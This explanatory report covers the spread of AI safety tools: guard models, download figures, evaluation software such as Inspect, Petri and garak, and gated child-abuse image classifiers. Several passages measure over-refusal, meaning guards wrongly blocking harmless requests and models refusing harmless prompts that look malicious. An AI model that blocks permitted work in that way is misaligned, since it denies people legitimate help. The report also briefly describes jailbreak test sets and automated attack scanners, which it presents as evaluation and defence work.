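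Llama Guard's future became less certain when Meta released a closed model, Muse Spark, in 2026. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that current Llama models would remain available but did not say whether Meta would develop new ones. Existing copies will keep working without Meta's help, but they will need retraining to detect new kinds of attack.

### How the method reached other companies

Most of the companies that followed Meta did not adopt Llama Guard itself. They built guard models from their own language models.

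| Company | Guard model | Built from | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | ShieldGemma | Gemma | The 9B version targets sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment |
| IBM | Granite Guardian | Granite | Also detects jailbreaks, profanity and invented facts |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | Three severity levels and 119 languages and dialects |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | Applies a policy that the operator writes |
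| ServiceNow | AprielGuard | Apriel | Covers attacks on agents and can explain its verdicts |
| Mistral | Shieldstral | Ministral | Answers written questions about text and images |

The general method of building a guard model has therefore spread well among companies that train models. We can infer little from this about smaller developers, who lack the staff to build a guard model and have to use an existing one unmodified. The method also may not have spread from Meta, since companies including OpenAI were already running their own moderation services.

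Terms of use can also slow the spread of safety tools. ServiceNow points out that some guard models were trained on text generated by closed models such as GPT-4, or on datasets with restrictive licences, which limits how others can use those guard models. A company that obeys a provider's ban on distillation may therefore be unable to build a safety tool from the outputs of that provider's models.

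Guard models have also spread through research. Li and colleagues at Huawei used Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to judge the answers in their ranking of open-weight models. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to filter training examples and grade the results. Guard models are easier to use in research than in products because wrong verdicts don't annoy customers, but the mistakes then enter the findings. In the Huawei ranking, Qwen3Guard, which is built from Qwen3, judged several Qwen models, one of which came second. A judge from a different model family would have been a useful check for bias, though this result doesn't show that the ranking was biased.

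A few organisations have documented using guard models in their own systems. HubSpot added protection from Purple Llama to its agents. Wikimedia's *Deploy gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on LiftWing* records the work of the foundation behind Wikipedia to run OpenAI's guard model on its own servers. The plan included checking the licence, storing the weights, trying a prototype with test users and building a production version that accepts custom policies. Wikimedia marked the task as resolved. This is good evidence that an organisation outside the AI industry can install such a tool, but an installed guard model may still screen little traffic or screen it badly.

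### Downloads and the explicit-image detector

The most popular safety tool on Hugging Face is much simpler than any of these. Laufer and colleagues found in 2025 that the most downloaded model on the site was an explicit-image detector from Falcons AI, a company in the United Arab Emirates. It labels each image "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work).

Most of the dated figures below come from Hugging Face, which reports a model's downloads over the past month. The detector's earlier figure comes from Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* (2025), and its later figure comes from Falcons AI's *Fine-Tuned Vision Transformer (ViT) for NSFW Image Classification*. The others come from Qwen's and Mistral's model pages, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, a mirror of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, and a list kept by the Hugging Face user 5OUNDWAVE5.

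| Tool | Date | Downloads in about a month |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit-image detector | 14 February 2025 | 50.8 million |
| Explicit-image detector | 14 June 2026 | 6.2 million |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 11 June 2026 | 1.3 million |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 5 January 2025 | 114,000 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 1 June 2026 | 59,000 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 24 August 2026 | 5,600 |
| Shieldstral, 3B | 5 August 2026 | 166 |

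Shieldstral had been out for only a day, so its figure doesn't indicate how popular it will become. The dates for the other tools also differ too much for an exact ranking. Some downloads also happen elsewhere. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists 8,200 downloads of OpenAI's smaller guard model through the LM Studio desktop app by 30 August 2026.

The detector's downloads fell by 88% in 16 months, but its use may not have fallen. For example, a company that starts 1,000 temporary servers a day, each of which downloads the detector, would account for 30,000 downloads a month. If the company then saved a copy on its own network, its downloads would fall to almost nothing while it screened as many images as before. A few very large users could greatly reduce the total by making this change.

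A count of runs comes closer to measuring use. Falcons AI's *nsfw_image_detection* had 154.8 million runs on the hosting service Replicate by 6 September 2026. Each run classifies an image, but some were presumably trials, and the total does not show what customers did with the results.

The detector may also be less accurate in a product than its test score suggests. Falcons AI reports 98% accuracy on its own test images. Suppose it makes mistakes equally often on explicit and ordinary images, and a website receives a million images, 1% of them explicit. The detector would catch 9,800 of the 10,000 explicit images but also flag 19,800 ordinary ones, so about two thirds of the flagged images would be harmless.

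The popularity of this explicit-image detector shows that a safety tool can spread very widely when businesses have their own reason to want it. Any site that accepts pictures risks losing advertisers and customers if explicit ones appear. But sites may be using the detector to screen photographs taken by their users, so the downloads are weak evidence that developers are adding safeguards to AI models. People can also use the detector to find and collect explicit images.

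### Missed harm and wrong blocks

A guard model that blocks more harmful text usually also blocks more harmless text. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) proposed that no guard can miss little harm, preserve useful answers, and avoid wrong blocks and delay all at once. They tested moderation services, specialised classifiers and general language models instructed to moderate.

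Their main measure was a version of the F1 score, which for harmful text is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful and $R$ is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. Kuamr and colleagues averaged this over the harmful and harmless classes, weighted by their size. A perfect score is 1.

| Guard | Harmless requests that look harmful | Harmful requests (SAGE) | Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Average delay in the attack tests |
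|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure service | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.07 seconds |
| Llama Guard | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.96 seconds |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning in steps | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 8.59 seconds |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.05 seconds |

Azure's service let the harmless requests through but missed almost all the SAGE requests. Claude caught nearly all of them but took over eight seconds, which is too long for most chat products. Results also varied between kinds of harmless text. Amazon's Bedrock service scored 0.94 on the harmless requests that look harmful and only 0.11 on another set of ordinary prompts.

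Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose service did well in their comparison, and several of them helped create the SAGE test set. Their figures also contradict the strictest version of their claim. Enkrypt's service was faster than OpenAI's moderation service and scored better on all three test sets in the table. When an operator adjusts one guard's threshold, reducing missed harm does increase wrong blocks, and vice versa, but a better guard can reduce both. The systems they tested are now old, so the scores are of historical interest.

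*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer guard models on 32,460 examples from nine public datasets. The researchers sorted the harmful examples into 15 categories they had devised, from hate speech to agents that break a company's rules. Three commercial language models agreed on the labels for 20,133 examples, and people settled the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned each guard model on part of the collection and retested it, including on two datasets they had excluded from training.

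| Guard model | F1 on harmful text before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, on the two unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 69.9% | 90.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 80.2% | 91.3% | 36.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 75.6% | 90.9% | 65.6% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the differences between the three guard models, so the choice of model may matter less than having examples that resemble the product's own traffic. The fine-tuned models had much lower F1 scores on the two unfamiliar datasets. Harmful examples may be rarer in those datasets, which would lower F1 even if the models recognised them equally well. But the drop is large, and it fits the prediction that safety tools lose accuracy when a developer moves them to a new setting.

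The training set contained about 20,600 labelled examples, which a small company is unlikely to have. Mo and colleagues were promoting their own system, which sends each conversation to specialised guard models. On familiar data, it was barely better than an ordinary fine-tuned model.

Mistral's comparison suggests that accuracy also depends on language. Llama Guard 4 scored 74.3% on WildGuardTest, a set of mostly English prompts, but 62.1% on a multilingual set. The drop was smaller for Qwen3Guard (88.2% to 84.3%) and Shieldstral (88.1% to 84.6%). Mistral ran these tests to promote Shieldstral, but it also published results where Shieldstral scored lower than other models. On a different multilingual set, for example, it scored 70.3% and OpenAI's guard model scored 83.9%.

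### Software for running safety tests

Safety evaluations need software to send each task to a model, let an agent use its tools, record what happens and score the result. AISI released Inspect for this purpose in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation combines a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them and a "scorer" that marks the result. Developers can run the same evaluation on many models without rewriting it.

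METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI agents, has been switching to Inspect from software it wrote. This is better evidence of adoption than a download, because METR already had a working system and switching took effort.

Anthropic built Petri, released in October 2025, on top of AISI's Inspect, and it automates more of the work. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an agent discovering fraud at the company where it works. One model then plays the user and simulates the tools while the model under test responds, and a third model grades the transcript. AISI used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, so each organisation has used the other's software. NVIDIA's garak works more like the scanners that look for security flaws in ordinary software. It sends a model large numbers of known attacks and uses detectors to flag the ones that worked.

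Meta has published test sets along with its guard models. CyberSecEval, released with the first Llama Guard, measures how often a model suggests insecure code or helps with a cyberattack. Meta's *Llama Protections* says the second version added harmless requests that look malicious, so that developers could also see how often a model wrongly refuses them. Meta worked with Stanford's HELM team to include these tests in HELM.

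A developer can install any of these programs in minutes and get a score the same day. Learning which tasks to run and what score should stop a release takes much longer. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, so a developer who ran only the first test would have wrongly expected the model to refuse the hacking tasks too. Petri's grades likewise depend on which situations the researcher thinks to describe.

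Evaluation software spreads most easily among organisations that already employ evaluators. Garak is free, yet very few of the agent projects that Dai and colleagues inspected had tests for the kinds of attack it automates.

### The Columbia Convening

François and colleagues reported the conclusions of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. The meeting produced a research agenda, a map of existing safety tools and a plan for better content filters.

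François and colleagues argue that developers who run open tools control them fully, so a supplier cannot change them without warning. When Groq later withdrew Llama Guard 4, customers who relied on Groq had to find a replacement or another host, while developers running private copies could carry on as before. François and colleagues also point out that some closed moderation services return a verdict without a probability, so the customer cannot work out how many more wrong blocks a stricter setting would cause. An open classifier gives its operator that information.

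The participants also reported few safety tests for images or for languages other than English, and weak defences against prompt injection and multi-step attacks on agents. They said that the communities most affected by AI harms had little say in the design of safety tools. François and colleagues add that new uses of AI appear so fast that it is hard to keep tools up to date, and that specialists in online platform moderation and specialists in responsible AI work separately and use different terms.

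Companies have since worked on some of these gaps. Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral screen images, Qwen3Guard covers many more languages than Llama Guard 3, and ServiceNow trained AprielGuard on examples of agents at work. In late 2025, ServiceNow considered attacks on agents neglected enough to make protection against them a main selling point. Guard models that accept a written policy give more control to whoever runs the product, but not necessarily to the people the product might harm.

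### Why some tools spread further than others

Price explains little about why these tools spread less readily than capabilities, because they are all free to download and cheap to run. In May 2026, Cloudflare charged $0.484 per million input tokens for Llama Guard 3, so checking a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $484. For most companies, wrongly blocked exchanges and staff time would cost more.

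| Tool | Ease of installation | Commercial need | Fit to local policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit-image detector | A few lines of code | Strong for any site that accepts images | Two fixed labels |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Small enough for modest hardware | Moderate for chat products | Fixed categories, with a middle level the operator can block or pass |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B, with extra software for images | Moderate for chat products | Fixed categories unless the developer fine-tunes it |
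| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | Needs a high-end data-centre chip | Strongest where rules are unusual | Any policy the operator can write |
| Inspect | Quick to install, slow to use well | Strong for evaluators, weak for most application builders | Any test the developer can design |

Ease and commercial need match the download figures better than fit does, although the ratings of need are judgements because nobody has surveyed it for these tools. The explicit-image detector is the least adaptable tool in the table and the most downloaded. The 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard can apply almost any policy, but it had less than 0.5% as many monthly downloads as Alibaba's smallest guard model. The difference in actual use may be smaller, because small models attract more automated downloads.

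How well a safety tool fits a developer's product may matter more after the download. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues, much as Narayanan and Kapoor did, that what counts as harmful depends on the product, so no single list of harms is correct. Qwen3Guard's list includes "politically sensitive topics", which it defines as harmful falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. A newspaper outside China might not want to rely on a model trained by Alibaba to identify such falsehoods. The newspaper could ignore that category, because Qwen3Guard's output names the categories found, but it could not easily correct the model's classifications.

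Guard models that accept a written policy solve this problem for organisations that can write a good policy. Mistral advises phrasing each policy as a single yes-or-no question and checking each one separately. Someone has to choose those questions, set the threshold and examine what the model wrongly blocks. Wikimedia has volunteers and staff with long experience of writing and enforcing content rules. A two-person company building a chatbot probably doesn't, and a fixed list that its host has already switched on may suit it better.

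## Safety tools shared only with approved users

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated images. OpenAI offers it free to organisations it has approved, but it can't be downloaded, unlike the guard models described so far, which are open to anyone. This is gated release, in which the owner of a tool decides who may use it.

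Most countries make it a crime to possess child sexual abuse material, so a developer who trains a classifier on such images cannot publish the images for others to check or build on. Publishing the classifier, like publishing a guard model, would also let attackers privately test ways to evade it. Owners of safety tests keep the questions secret so that they don't end up in training data.

### Matching known images and detecting new ones

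Companies can find known abuse images without an AI classifier by using perceptual hash matching. A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file, which serves as its fingerprint. Matching has four steps:

1. A clearing house confirms that an image shows abuse and computes its hash. In the United States this is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit.
2. The clearing house shares a list of hashes with companies but keeps the images.
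3. When a user uploads an image, the company's software computes its hash.
4. The software compares the new hash $h$ with each hash $k$ on the list and reports a match if few enough digits differ:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}|h_i-k_i|\le t$$

Here $n$ is the number of digits, each 0 or 1, and $t$ is the largest difference that counts as a match. Meta's PDQ software uses 256 digits. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or compresses the image, so the software can still recognise it, whereas changing one pixel would completely change an ordinary checksum. A higher $t$ catches more heavily altered copies but also produces more false matches.

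Hashes largely solve the legal problem because they let a company search for an image that it has never seen and could not lawfully keep. The company needs both matching software and a list of hashes, and OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns developers that some services provide only one of the two. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, dominates this market. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, offers PhotoDNA sublicences to eligible companies through a free programme. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also recommends Image Intercept, a matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline. Image Intercept takes little technical skill to set up, but only eligible small businesses and startups can use it.

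A newly made image won't match any list of known abuse images, but classifiers can estimate whether it shows abuse. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free software for online safety teams, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that classifiers have become more important as sextortion and generative AI produce new material.

Fewer than five classifiers for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are on the market, according to *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that two of them, from the nonprofit Thorn and from Google, account for the overwhelming majority of the use that online platforms disclose. Some developers train a classifier directly on confirmed CSAM. Others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, which avoids handling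 illegal images but can miss abuse where the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. A safety engineer choosing between products usually can't find out which method a supplier used.

Restricted tools have nonetheless reached at least one leading laboratory. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes how the company checks uploads to its products with Thorn's hash library and classifier. Thorn had already done work that few companies can legally or easily repeat. A shortage of money does not explain why OpenAI used Thorn's tools, since it could afford to build its own and later did.

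### What OpenAI's classifier does and how well

OpenAI trained and tested its classifier with help from NCMEC, which holds images from past cases. An approved organisation sends an image to OpenAI over the internet and receives a score for how likely the image is to show abuse. A separate signal indicates whether the image may be AI-generated, which can help reviewers decide what to examine first.

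To be approved, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. An organisation that OpenAI rejects can't use the company's ordinary moderation service instead, because that service checks only text for sexual content involving minors, and OpenAI tells developers not to send the service suspected CSAM.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the main result, which comes from OpenAI's own evaluation on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. It also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, but this follows from the same result. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still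 find about 200. The share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%, and reviewers would look at 320 harmless images instead of 800. Neither of OpenAI's figures shows how many abusive images both tools missed.

Three early partners also tested the classifier.

| Tester | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | Covers only the strongest flags, and some of the other 28% may have been known CSAM |
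| invideo AI, which makes video software | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Depends on the company's rules for banning users |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Does not count harmless images flagged by mistake |

The partners measured different things, so their results do not show that the classifier works better for one company than another. OpenAI published all three results in its launch announcement and had reason to choose favourable ones.

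Results may also change when another company uses the tool. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that the images in OpenAI's evaluation came from ChatGPT and that other services may see different results. As with the explicit-image detector, the share of correct flags also depends on how common the targeted images are:

$$\text{share of correct flags}=\frac{aR}{aR+(1-a)f}$$

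Here $a$ is the share of images that show abuse, $R$ is the share of those the classifier catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless images it wrongly flags. Suppose $R$ is 80% and $f$ is one in 10,000. If one image in 1,000 shows abuse, 89% of flags are correct. If only one in 100,000 does, 7% of flags are correct, and reviewers spend most of their time on harmless images. A company therefore has to choose its own threshold for the score and decide how many reviewers it needs.

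### What happens after a flag

A classifier's score alone does not establish that an image is illegal, so a trained person has to look at it. If the image shows abuse, the company has to decide what to do about the account, keep a record, and send NCMEC a report with enough detail to help investigators find the suspect. A small developer that can call a classifier in a few lines of code may have no system for any of this.

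ROOST's Coop is free review software that a company runs on its own servers. It includes queues for reviewers, automatic enforcement rules, appeals and built-in reporting to NCMEC. It already supported hash matching and Google's classifier, and OpenAI connected its own classifier at launch. A company that uses Coop can add another detector later without rebuilding its review process.

Coop also helps applicants get OpenAI's approval, because it provides the review and reporting system that OpenAI requires. ROOST, which makes Coop, says no other free tool provides both review and reporting. Coop does not provide reviewers. OpenAI's guidance recommends training reviewers and supporting their wellbeing, because the work exposes them to disturbing images, and developers still have to pay for this even when the classifier and review software are free.

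When someone tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT, OpenAI can show a warning, remove the conversation and suspend access for 24 hours. A company that borrows a classifier from OpenAI doesn't also get these powers, so it has to write and enforce its own rules. It can get some help with monitoring, though. OpenAI asks developers who use its models to attach a stable, anonymised identifier for each user, so that it can trace repeated abuse to one person without cutting off the developer's other customers. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme goes further by letting companies exchange signals about child exploitation across platforms, and OpenAI has begun to take part.

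### Reporting law and the clearing house

The law gives companies a stronger reason to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than to find most other harmful content. A company that knowingly keeps CSAM commits a crime. American online services must also report CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. NCMEC reviews each report and passes it to the police.

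NCMEC also makes the tools easier to build and use. It can lawfully hold material that a software company cannot, so it can supply hash lists and help with training and testing. Because NCMEC receives reports from many companies, ROOST could build one reporting link that works for all of them. A developer whose guard model catches a request for help with a biological weapon usually has no comparable office to confirm the danger, add the request to a shared list and pass it to investigators.

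American law requires companies to report CSAM they find but not to search for it, so a company that never looks may avoid both the cost of reviewing images and the duty to report them. According to ROOST, a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. ROOST blames a lack of tools and warns that stricter rules without better tools could leave only established companies able to comply. But some of the providers that file few or no reports may have little to report, and others may prefer not to search.

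Free tools make it possible to test ROOST's explanation. If many small companies begin reporting after they gain access to Coop and OpenAI's classifier, a lack of tools was probably holding them back. The number of companies reporting for the first time would be a better measure than the total number of reports, because a single large company could raise the total by searching more thoroughly. ROOST itself cautions that reports reflect how much companies detect rather than how much abuse occurs.

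### The first model card for such a classifier

Before November 2026, companies that bought a CSAM classifier knew little about its accuracy. Without error rates, a safety team may set the classifier's threshold badly or assign too few reviewers. In April 2026, François and colleagues wrote that organisations routinely give up on child safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to integrate them.

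François and colleagues attribute this secrecy partly to a lack of competition. Developers of general-purpose models publish model cards partly to win users who are comparing many similar products, but a company looking for a CSAM classifier has few to choose from and would find it costly to switch. Suppliers also don't want to publish first, because one that admits to missing 20% of images looks bad if its rivals publish nothing.

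Some people also worry that describing a classifier's weaknesses would help criminals. François and colleagues reply that attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that companies should use several defences so that no single failure is enough for an attack to succeed. This is a good argument for publishing error rates, since a table of averages gives an attacker limited help, but a less convincing one for publishing the classifier itself.

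OpenAI published a model card with its CSAM classifier, and ROOST describes the card as the first for any classifier of this kind. The card includes test results, intended uses, known limitations and guidance on fitting the classifier into a wider child safety system (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders can read the card without approval, so the documentation can spread further than the tool.

The most troubling result in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) is that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The researchers say that if the test images are representative, the classifier could leave Black children less protected. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement.

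They still welcomed the card, because nobody can fix or compensate for a gap they don't know about. A company could, for example, lower its threshold so that more images go to human review. Other suppliers may have the same problem or a worse one, but they publish no comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues also criticise the categories, because American racial labels do not measure how a person looks in an image.

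ROOST also notes that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. The results in the card come from OpenAI, and the card calls for shared, independent tests. François and colleagues had proposed that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF run such tests on a set of verified images kept on a secure server. Developers would send in their classifiers and receive scores broken down by type of image and group of children, so nobody outside that body would need to handle the images.

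These reviewers are not wholly independent. Camille François and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote both articles. François is the founding president of ROOST, which helped launch the classifier, and Mitchell helped invent model cards. Their interests might incline them to praise the release, but they also drew attention to its worst result.

### Secret test questions and nuclear expertise

The security company Gray Swan keeps its test questions private but lets others reuse its charts and data if they credit the company. Someone who fine-tunes a model can therefore look up the original model's score but can't run the same test to see whether the fine-tuning weakened its refusals.

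Repeating Gray Swan's work would be expensive. The public contests that supply its attacks have paid more than $1 million in prizes and produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. A secure server like the one François and colleagues propose would suit these tests too, because a developer could submit a modified model and get a score without seeing the questions. Somebody would have to pay to run the tests, and limit repeated submissions so developers couldn't gradually tune their models to the hidden questions.

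In 2025, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Such a classifier has to separate dangerous questions from those of a physics student or someone worried about a power station. Governments keep much of the relevant knowledge secret, so a company working alone would struggle to write good training examples or check its results.

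Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. A developer given only the approach would still need access to nuclear experts, and would have to build its own classifier and run it on its own traffic. A large American laboratory can probably arrange access to experts with its government, but a small company abroad may have no agency willing to help.

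### Developers whom gating shuts out

OpenAI's classifier is free to use, but its conditions favour organisations with staff and a legal identity. A person who publishes an image model under a pseudonym has no organisation for OpenAI to vet and probably no reviewers. A company outside the United States may have to report to its own national authority as well as to NCMEC. Any approved company also has to send its users' images to OpenAI, which its customers or local privacy law may not allow.

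Even an approved open-weight developer cannot include the classifier in a download, because OpenAI keeps it on its own servers. A company that hosts an open-weight image generator for customers could apply for access and screen its images, but someone running the same generator on a private computer can avoid screening altogether. That person could also delete a downloadable classifier, but providing one would still help the many developers who want protection and would leave it switched on.

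Some of this exclusion is intentional. A hobbyist who has no way to report CSAM should not be collecting flagged images, and in many countries would be breaking the law by doing so. Approval also keeps out some people who would use the classifier to practise evading it. Applicants need a working review process, so an approved organisation is more likely to use the tool properly than someone who downloads a guard model out of curiosity.

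Owners can make gating less harmful by restricting only what needs protection. Meta, for example, publishes the code for PDQ, while clearing houses control the hash lists. Likewise, anyone can install Coop or read OpenAI's model card, and only the classifier requires approval. A small company can therefore set up its review process and learn the classifier's weaknesses before it applies. The harm from the remaining restriction depends largely on how many capable applicants OpenAI turns away and whether they can get a comparable tool from Google or Thorn.
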